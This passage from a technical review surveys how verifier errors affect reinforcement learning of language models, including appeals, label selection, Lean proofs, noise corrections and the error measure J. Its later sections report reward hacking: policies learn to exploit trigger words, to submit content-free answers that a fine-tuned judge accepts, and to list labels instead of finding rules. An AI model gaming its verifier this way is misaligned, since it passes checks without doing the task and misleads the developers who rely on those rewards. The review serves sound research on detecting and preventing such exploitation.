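Reinforcement learning methods that limit the use of a second check mostly use simpler rules. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) consults a small language model only when a rule-based matcher rejects an answer. If the model classifies the answer as equivalent to the reference, the rollout earns full reward.

Xu and colleagues found that the matcher rejected a correct answer in about 20% of rollouts during training. Early in training, it rejected all eight rollouts for about half of the problems, whereas two larger language models that checked the same answers found no correct rollout for only 35%. So for about 15% of problems, the policy got no gradient even though it had found a correct answer.

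To make appeals fast, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reply only "True" or "False", using 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. This model added 6% to the time per training step. A version that reasoned before replying was too slow to be practical in training.

Appeals raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.2% to 60.0%, gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to match, and where the gains were 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the gains averaged 0.2 and 1.6 points. Those three used the same rule-based matcher for grading, which may have hidden some of the improvement. But the matcher was known to reject correct answers to the training problems,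 so appeals would probably help less on a typical dataset.

Appeals can also add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. In the earlier audit, 61.5% of the answers the matcher rejected were wrong. If TinyV accepted 10% of those, every 100 appeals would reward about six wrong answers. The benchmark gains suggest that any added false positives did not outweigh the recovered answers in these runs, but they do not rule out a pattern that the model would learn to exploit in a longer run.

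A larger second check may not bring a larger gain. Gupta and Joshi report that another combination of a matcher and a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Appeals can also be used to estimate the matcher's false negative rate. Cai and colleagues do this by sending about 10% of rejections to a small model.

### Choosing which tasks to label

The expensive resource can also be the correct answer to a problem. In mathematics, one correct answer is enough to check every rollout for that problem, so the developer has to choose which problems to label, not which rollouts to check. For unlabelled problems, the cheapest substitute is majority voting, which rewards the most common answer in the group. This can reinforce a common mistake until training collapses.

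*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a label would change the update. It computes the group's advantages twice, once using the majority answer and once using the correct answer, and takes the distance between the two lists. The paper calls this distance the *corrective advantage gap*.

Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20. If 12 is correct, the gap is 0 and a label would be wasted. If 15 is correct, majority voting gives the two correct rollouts an advantage of −1.29 instead of 1.73, and the gap over the whole group is 5.28. If no answer is correct, the true advantages are all 0 and the gap is 2.83. A label is therefore most valuable when the majority is wrong but a minority is right, because it stops the policy from learning the mistake and gives it a correct answer to learn from.

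Nobody can calculate the gap without the label, so CARE, a method from Wang and colleagues, predicts it. CARE trains two small neural networks that use information the rollouts already provide, such as the spread of answers, the lengths of the responses and the policy's internal activations. One network estimates the probability that the majority answer is correct. CARE keeps the majority answer for the problems with the highest estimates, and reduces their advantages in proportion to the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. For the remaining problems, the other network predicts the gap. CARE requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest from the update. Both networks keep learning from the new labels.

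Wang and colleagues compared CARE with other ways of using labels for 20% of the problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen3 base model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority voting only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| The 20% with the largest true gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
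| CARE, 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels brought almost no benefit, because the policy still trained on wrong majority answers among the other 80% of problems. CARE even beat the method that used the true gaps. It can hardly have chosen better labels than a method with access to the correct answers, so its advantage must come from discarding unreliable majority answers on the unlabelled problems, which the other methods kept for training.

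A further test supports this explanation. The other methods consistently did better when they trained only on their labelled problems than when they also used majority answers. Choosing labels carefully still mattered, since CARE did worse when a random choice replaced the gap prediction. But a developer with a limited budget should first stop rewarding answers that are probably wrong.

The experiment simulated expensive labels by hiding existing reference answers. A software task would benefit less if each label were an engineer's verdict on one patch, because that verdict would not apply to the other seven attempts. A new test for the date parser would be closer to CARE's labels, since the developer could run it on all eight attempts.

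### One proof for each group

A formal proof checker can replace the reference answer, but translating a problem into Lean and searching for a proof takes much more work than comparing two answers. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) limits this work to one answer per problem. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the Lean pipeline tries to prove that the most common answer is correct. If it succeeds, the rollouts with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With 128 problems per update, the pipeline checks 128 answers from 1,024 rollouts.

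The pipeline often fails to find a proof, because the answer is wrong or because the translation or search failed. When this happens, Chen and colleagues give the majority answer a very small penalty and reward the other rollouts according to how many of the remaining rollouts agree with them. The rewards in the group add up to 0.

This fallback has a side effect when GRPO normalises the rewards. If five rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, and Lean proves nothing, the advantages are about −0.03 for 12, 1.20 for 15 and −2.26 for 20. The update barely discourages 12 and strongly encourages 15, which is also unverified. If 12 was correct and the proof search failed, the update trains the policy towards a wrong answer.

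Chen and colleagues trained three models and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks. They also tried other fallbacks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no proofs | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or else reward the majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, or else no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or else the fallback above | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
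| Correct answers known | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

On average, the full method scored about as well as training with known answers, but the results varied by benchmark. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.8% with proofs and 18.3% with known answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, it scored 50.0% with proofs and 45.1% with known answers.

If the majority answer earns a reward whether or not Lean proves it, the top two rows should have the same rewards under the paper's own formula. Yet their scores differ by as much as 7.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reinforcing unverified answers, but plain majority voting also reinforces them. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, the gap reflects variation between training runs, which makes the gains of one or two points elsewhere in the table weak evidence.

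Chen and colleagues measured the Lean pipeline's recall at 88.0%; its precision, reported earlier, was 84.5%. A language-model judge had 75.9% precision and 96.1% recall. The Lean pipeline therefore rewarded fewer wrong answers but missed more correct ones, mainly because of mistakes in translating the problems.

### A process model for groups that all fail

When all eight attempts fail, the outcome check provides no gradient, but a softer check may still show which attempt came closest. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of a solution, only when every attempt fails.

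Consulting the process model only after complete failure limits how much the policy can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that when the process model alone supplied the reward, training collapsed, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Restricting the process model to cases of complete failure avoided this collapse.

The number of calls also falls as the policy improves. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, all eight fail in 66% of groups. At a success rate of 20%, this happens in 17% of groups, and at 50%, in fewer than 1%. On tasks the policy never solves, however, the process model still determines the entire update, so the policy could learn to earn high scores from it without making progress on the task.

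The arrangement also can't correct a mistake by the outcome check. If all eight patches are wrong but one passes the date parser's tests, the group no longer counts as a complete failure, so the process model isn't used and the update reinforces the wrong patch that passed.

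## Verifier errors the agent cannot exploit

Even a ladder with appeals and audits gives some wrong verdicts, and the policy trains on them. If the errors are random, the policy can't learn to produce them, because nothing about a wrong patch makes the verifier more likely to accept it. Random errors mostly slow training, and J determines how much.

### How J scales the update

Suppose the date parser's test suite accepts 20% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of correct ones, regardless of what the patches look like. Let A be the average advantage that a rollout would get if the suite accepted it, and R the average advantage it would get if the suite rejected it. The average advantages of correct and wrong patches are then

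correct: (1 − FN rate) × A + FN rate × R

wrong: FP rate × A + (1 − FP rate) × R

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

correct − wrong = (1 − FP rate − FN rate) × (A − R) = J × (A − R)

An accepted rollout always scores higher than a rejected one, so A − R is positive, and the sign of J determines whether correct or wrong patches have the higher average advantage. When J is positive, correct patches have the higher average and the policy improves. When J is 0, the two averages are equal and the policy drifts according to which patches happened to pass. When J is negative, wrong patches have the higher average and training makes them more likely.

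If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, A − R is always 0.875 in a group of eight, so the learning signal is proportional to J. With the division, A − R varies between about 1.8 and 2.6, depending on how many of the other rollouts pass. The example suite has a J of 0.7, and its gap between correct and wrong patches is 70% of a perfect verifier's when half of the patches are correct. When only 5% are correct, it is 58%, because a correct patch that would have been the only one accepted often shares its advantage with false positives.

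Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for p, the share of attempts that are wrong:

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 however noisy the verifier is, so random errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends. When J is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long. Progress is slow when nearly all attempts are wrong or nearly all are correct. If the policy never produces a correct solution, p stays at 1 whatever J is.

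The prediction of an equal endpoint assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty, which many developers add to keep the policy close to the original model. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so even unlimited training doesn't recover all of the lost accuracy.

### Random errors in training runs

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the problems' unit tests as the oracle and randomly reversed some of the verdicts. The model made eight attempts at each problem and went through the set twice. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems solved on the first try, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

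| FP rate | FN rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results followed J closely. With a J of 0.7, the policy made 73% of the gain it made with accurate verdicts, and with a slightly negative J it lost almost all its ability. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verdicts would eventually have caught up.

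At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but their own formulas imply the opposite. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives, but only as 1/t with them.

The early part of training explains this better. When few attempts are correct, a high false positive rate makes acceptance common, so each accepted attempt gets a smaller advantage. For a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts in a group of eight is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. The order reverses once more than half of the policy's attempts are correct. False positives may therefore be more harmful on hard tasks, and false negatives on easy ones. The experiment can't test this because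 it compared the two at only one value of J.

Policies have learned mathematics from even noisier rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on accurate rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. J alone can't explain why Qwen tolerated more noise than Llama.

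The effect of verifier errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single rollouts. Gupta and Joshi report that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that reversing the verdicts for up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Much of the difference probably arises because each rollout's advantage is computed relative to its group. If all eight patches in a group are wrong, accepting every one produces no gradient, whereas accepting only one strongly reinforces it. When each verdict has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong patch is accepted in 57% of such groups.

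The training recipe can make random errors much more harmful. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no limit on the size of each update, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. When they restored the limit in a short follow-up, they recovered about 6 points.

### Correcting the update

A training algorithm can account for a verifier's error rates if the developer knows them. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in October 2025 and revised the work in 2026. If the false positive rate is 0.1 and the false negative rate is 0.2, then J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, is 0.7.

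The *backward correction* changes the rewards so that their averages are right:

corrected reward = (reward − FP rate) / J

A reward of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7, or about −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time and averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages.

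Normalising these rewards within the group would undo the correction. The correction scales all the rewards by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. For example, if the verifier accepts two of eight answers, those two get a corrected reward of 1.29 and the other six get −0.14. The mean is 0.214 and the standard deviation is 0.619, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as the original rewards of 1 and 0 would give. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the optimiser.

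The backward correction requires both error rates and becomes unstable when J is small. With an FP rate of 0.4 and an FN rate of 0.5, the corrected rewards are 6 and −4, so a single wrong verdict can have a large effect.

The *forward correction* needs only the FN rate. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted rollout's log-probability by the FN rate, here 0.2, and that of a rejected rollout by the FN rate minus 1, here −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, the update therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct answers more likely because probabilities must add up to 1. The FP rate affects only the size of the update, which the developer can adjust through the learning rate.

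If errors are random, neither correction changes the average direction of an update made without group normalisation. Raw rewards of 1 and 0 give, on average, J times the update an accurate verifier would give, and the forward weights are those rewards minus 0.8. The corrections do change how much the updates vary, how strong they are relative to the KL penalty, and how the algorithm treats groups with identical verdicts. When all eight answers in a group are rejected, GRPO gets no gradient, but the forward weights, as Cai and colleagues define them, make all eight less likely. Some of the gains in their experiments may come from these differences.

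### Estimating the error rate during training

Cai and colleagues estimate the FN rate by sending a random share of the rule-based matcher's rejections to TinyV, a small model that rechecks them. Suppose the matcher accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, TinyV checks 70 of the 700 rejections, and it finds 6 of those correct. The developer then estimates that 60 of the 700 were correct. If the developer assumes that the 300 accepted answers are also correct, the estimated FN rate is 60 / 360, or about 17%. A moving average updates this estimate as the policy changes.

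False positives from TinyV would inflate the estimated false negative rate. If TinyV also accepted 10% of the wrong answers among the 70, it would accept about 12 in total, and the estimated rate would rise to about 29%. The forward correction can tolerate errors of roughly this size. When the true rate was 20%, using any value from 10% to 30% made little difference to accuracy. The backward correction did worse when the developer overestimated the error rates.

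In training with real verifiers, the forward correction brought modest gains. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based matcher | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
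| Matcher with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Matcher with appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the matcher alone. Appeals without the correction scored below the matcher for three of the four models, whereas Xu and colleagues found gains for both models they tested. Training on the judge's verdicts left Llama-3.2-3B worse than it started. Random errors would cause such a decline only if J were negative, so the judge's errors probably followed some pattern.

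Cai and colleagues also simulated errors that depend on an answer's format. The FP rate was 20%, and the FN rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. J was positive for every format, at either 0.75 or 0.35, but uncorrected training still lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6. So a positive J doesn't guarantee improvement when errors aren't random. The backward correction raised the score to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9, even though both assume constant error rates.

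### Tests that always accept the same wrong programs

Real test suites make systematic rather than random errors when they accept wrong programs. For example, a suite that never tests a date from 1900 accepts the same leap-year mistake every time, so the error doesn't average out over repeated attempts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) measured how such errors affect a policy during training.

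The experiment used 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. In one condition, a program earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

The policy earned 8.37 points more training reward with the original tests than with the stricter ones, but this brought no advantage on new tasks. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the larger kind of suite, the policy trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Part of the gap in training reward arose because the stricter suite sometimes rejected valid programs.

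The interval rules out a large loss from the weak tests but still allows a meaningful one. Training raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, so a loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of the gain.

The policy did not learn to produce more false positives. They appeared at their usual rate from the first steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single exploit. Correct programs and false positives in the same group earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the false positives. But in 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only wrong programs.

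Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in false positives, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a small rise. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the same gaps.

A developer can find most of these gaps before training. For each task, the study sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the stricter ones. Ranking tasks by this share closely matched ranking them by false positives in training, with a correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were apparent false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

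The 18 worst suites produced about half of all the false positives, so repairing them could remove about half of these errors. This is an estimate based on where the errors occurred, since the study did not repair any suites. Some of the 18 rank among the worst because of faults in the stricter tests, so a developer would have to check both sets of tests.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A wrong reference answer does more damage than a missing test because it makes the verifier reject correct work. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mathematics problems whose reference answers were supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. Earlier researchers had used the same data and concluded that a model could learn well from entirely wrong labels. Zhu and Kang found that many of those labels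 were right. They removed 16.4% of the problems, leaving 12,769 whose labels they had rechecked and considered wrong.

Training on these problems gave lower scores than training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC competition problems. It did no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The policy also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts.

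The policy can earn reward by repeating its own mistake, but only on problems where that mistake is the label. It doesn't learn a trick that works on new problems, so Gupta and Joshi group these errors with those the policy can't exploit. The policy still learns bad mathematics, because the labels reward mistakes it is already inclined to make.

The forward correction can't repair this because it uses only average error rates, which don't show which labels are wrong. Suppose half of the labels are wrong, so the verifier rejects about half of all correct answers (an FN rate of 0.5). The correction then gives every accepted answer a weight of 0.5 and every rejected answer a weight of −0.5. On a mislabelled problem, the policy's usual mistake gets 0.5 and the correct answer gets −0.5.

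Zhu and Kang found that when 50% of the labels were wrong, the forward correction and several other modified algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO, scoring more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct labels. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

Calculating J for each task helps explain why a weak test suite did little harm and wrong labels did a lot. A suite that accepts every correct program has no false negatives, so J can't fall below 0 on any task, even if the suite always accepts some particular mistake. A verifier with a wrong label rejects every correct answer, so its false negative rate is 1 and J is negative if it accepts any wrong answers. The average J can be well above 0 while training makes the policy worse on some tasks.

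Human mistakes in reference answers cause similar losses. Zhu and Kang corrected the annotation errors in their sample of 600 database-query tasks. Five models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

The titles *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the kind of error each paper covers, which is random mistakes in the first and labels that match the model's own mistakes in the second. The losses are also closer than the titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model scored a little over 3 points lower on MATH-500 when half of the labels were wrong, while Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differed, but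 part of the disagreement is over how large a loss is acceptable.

### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

Almost all of this evidence comes from Qwen models. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of which used a Qwen model. Most of the studies trained on mathematics, and few used policies with more than 32 billion parameters. Some of the main results come from a single run.

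Bad rewards may do unusually little harm to Qwen models on the older benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests it had seen many of them before. In one study, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's improvement largely disappeared on problems from 2025.

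Researchers still disagree about the cause of that improvement, and have proposed memorised problems, a side effect of limiting the size of updates, and the strength of the original model. When Zhu and Kang trained the same model with random numbers as reference answers, its scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below those of the untrained model. The theory predicts no systematic change in either case, because random rewards and random answer keys both give a J close to 0.

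There is even less evidence for agents. Gupta and Joshi found audits of agents' verifiers but no studies of how verification errors affect agents in training. An agent repairing the date parser might take dozens of steps before it receives a single verdict, and nobody has established how well J predicts learning in that setting.

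## Verifier errors the agent learns to exploit

The weak test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did limited harm, probably in part because the wrong programs they accepted had little in common. But when accepted wrong rollouts share a feature that the policy can reproduce on new tasks, the FP rate can climb from a fraction of a percent to nearly 100%, which brings J down to about 0 however good the verifier was at the start.

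### How a rare false positive takes over

A false positive can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it, because the optimiser can't reinforce a rollout that never occurs. It must also earn more on average than the policy's honest attempts. A very simple policy shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose the policy chooses among a few behaviours and has one adjustable number for each, and a higher number makes that behaviour more likely. Without group normalisation, training changes each number at the rate

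share of rollouts with the behaviour × (its average reward − average reward of all rollouts)

Suppose the date parser's verifier always accepts a trick that appears in one of every 1,000 rollouts, while honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. The trick earns about 0.9 more than the average rollout, so its number rises at a rate of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Once the trick appears in 1% of rollouts, its number rises about ten times as fast. If honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, the trick would earn only 0.05 more than average, and its number would at first rise 1/18 as fast.

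If honest success stays at 10%, the trick takes about nine-tenths of the time it needs to grow from 0.1% to 50% of rollouts just to reach 1%. A developer who reads a few rollouts a day could easily miss it until shortly before it takes over. In a real run, honest attempts usually improve too, which shrinks the trick's advantage, so whether it takes over depends partly on how quickly they improve.

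*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested both conditions on model judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. The study covered 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, and measured how often the judge accepted each kind and how often the policy wrote it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per training step gives the *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. If 2% of 256 responses are of one kind and the judge accepts that kind 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3.

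The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote such answers unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on examples that included the patterns at different rates, then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest FP rate in only six of the 12 runs, and it was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below about 1.9, and halving the exposure roughly doubled the time before exploitation began.

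The policy exploited a verifier flaw in 12 of 21 fine-tuned runs on hard problems, which the original model solved 17% of the time, and in none of the 12 runs on easier problems, which the original model solved 76% of the time. On a hard problem, the exploit is often the only accepted answer in its group, so it gets a much larger advantage than it would on an easier problem.

Fixing one flaw in a verifier may just lead the agent to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, the policy went on to exploit a different one in all four runs. Even without such a rule, a second exploit sometimes replaced the first. Once most rollouts use the same exploit, its acceptance rate becomes the average, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

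These experiments are more useful for predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first than for predicting how long an ordinary policy would take to find one. The 12 runs that showed exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies, and the control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

### Planted flaws in an arithmetic verifier

Exploiting a verifier's errors does not always ruin a policy. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the possible outcomes by adding one flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so a program could compute the true answer. Two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained for up to 500 steps, making four attempts at each of 64 problems per step. With an accurate verifier, their share of correct answers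 rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Two of the planted flaws made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. The policy improved but levelled off too early with one word, and lost nearly all its ability with the other. Gupta and Joshi report a final pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, of 85.6% for the accurate verifier, 64.3% for the plateau and 0.6% for the collapse.

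The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The harmless-looking word came with answers in which the model still worked through the sum. With the other word, the model wrote something that resembled a computer program and then made up its output, so rewarding that word also rewarded the invented result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that the oracle would give to answers containing the trigger. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so the oracle would give each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three answers contain the trigger and one of them is correct, the conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3, or about 0.19. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

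The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers. Common triggers tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Less common triggers usually died out if the value was negative, but could spread if it was positive, because training on correct answers made them more frequent. Even these less common triggers appeared in at least 5% of answers before training, hundreds of times as often as all the natural patterns that Lyu and colleagues counted. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens after a policy reaches a flaw than of whether it will reach one.

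A lower FP rate at the start did not guarantee a better result. One flawed verifier accepted any answer within a certain relative error of the correct one. Its FP rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every attempt passed and the policy had little left to learn from. A second verifier halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers and so began with a higher J, but the policy ended up worse, especially with the larger model. This was probably because the reward pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low.

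Systematic false negatives did much less damage. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the policy switched to other formats and caught up. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the policy, a Qwen model, recovered by learning to answer in Chinese. A policy can avoid a false negative by changing how it presents correct work, provided the verifier accepts some other form. If a verifier rejected every answer to a class of problems, the policy would learn nothing from them.

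Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with the oracle at regular intervals. When they used the oracle once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. In the case that collapsed, this schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the oracle every two steps.

In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the steps it scored gave no gradient, and the policy learned only from the steps the oracle scored. This works easily when the trigger is compatible with good work. When the trigger brings bad work with it, nine in ten updates can reinforce the bad work before the oracle discourages it.

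For the date-bug run described earlier, having engineers score every tenth update would cost about $40,000, and having them score every second update would cost about $200,000. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of flaw the verifier has before choosing how often to use the oracle, but the kind of flaw is hard to identify in advance.

### Flaws that policies found on their own

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (May 2025) reports the clearest natural case of a policy exploiting verifier errors. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with a two-stage ladder in which a rule-based matcher checked each mathematical answer first and a language model could overturn its rejections. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o score responses to 1,000 training problems and treated its verdicts as the oracle.

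The training reward stayed close to the oracle's with the matcher alone, and also with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second stage. Fine-tuning that model to be a better judge raised its precision on answers the matcher had rejected from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But around step 450 of the policy's training, the reward from the fine-tuned judge shot up because the policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content. The oracle's reward did not rise with it and later fell steeply.

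The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when training used the matcher alone and 57.3 when it used the judge before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but less useful for training. The matcher's near-perfect precision gave no protection against answers that only the judge would accept, because the judge could overturn the matcher's rejections.

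The original judge also accepted many worthless answers in a separate test, but the policy never exploited it. The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough. Lyu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that the policy usually had too little exposure to the original judge's flaws to learn to exploit them. They trained the same starting policies against both judges and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted two important patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

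Some model judges were harder to exploit. The researchers also trained a policy against xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict directly instead of writing out its reasoning. The average reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout. They argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. The comparison covers few judges, which also had different training data, so it doesn't establish that the direct verdict protected xVerify.

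Chance also affects whether training collapses. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues trained a policy against a yes/no judge on the MATH problems ten times, using a different random seed each time. Five runs collapsed, mostly to blank answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. One successful run therefore does not show that a verifier is safe to reuse.

A deterministic program can also be exploited if it checks the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied an inductive-logic task in which a model has to find a general rule that explains labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether each example got the right label, so trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the training reward and the true reward began to separate at about step 250, and by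 step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a scale of 10.

The mathematics matcher compared answers with a reference that the policy didn't have, but the logic task's prompt contained the labels that the verifier checked. The date parser's visible tests have the same weakness.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict seem to reduce the problem without removing it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) compared fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter judges that reasoned first with ones that answered directly, on tasks where no program could check the result. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge. Policies trained with either kind of judge eventually earned very high rewards from their own judge. Under the reference judge, policies trained with non-reasoning judges fell to very low scores. Those trained with reasoning judges peaked higher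 and then declined, though by less, as training continued.

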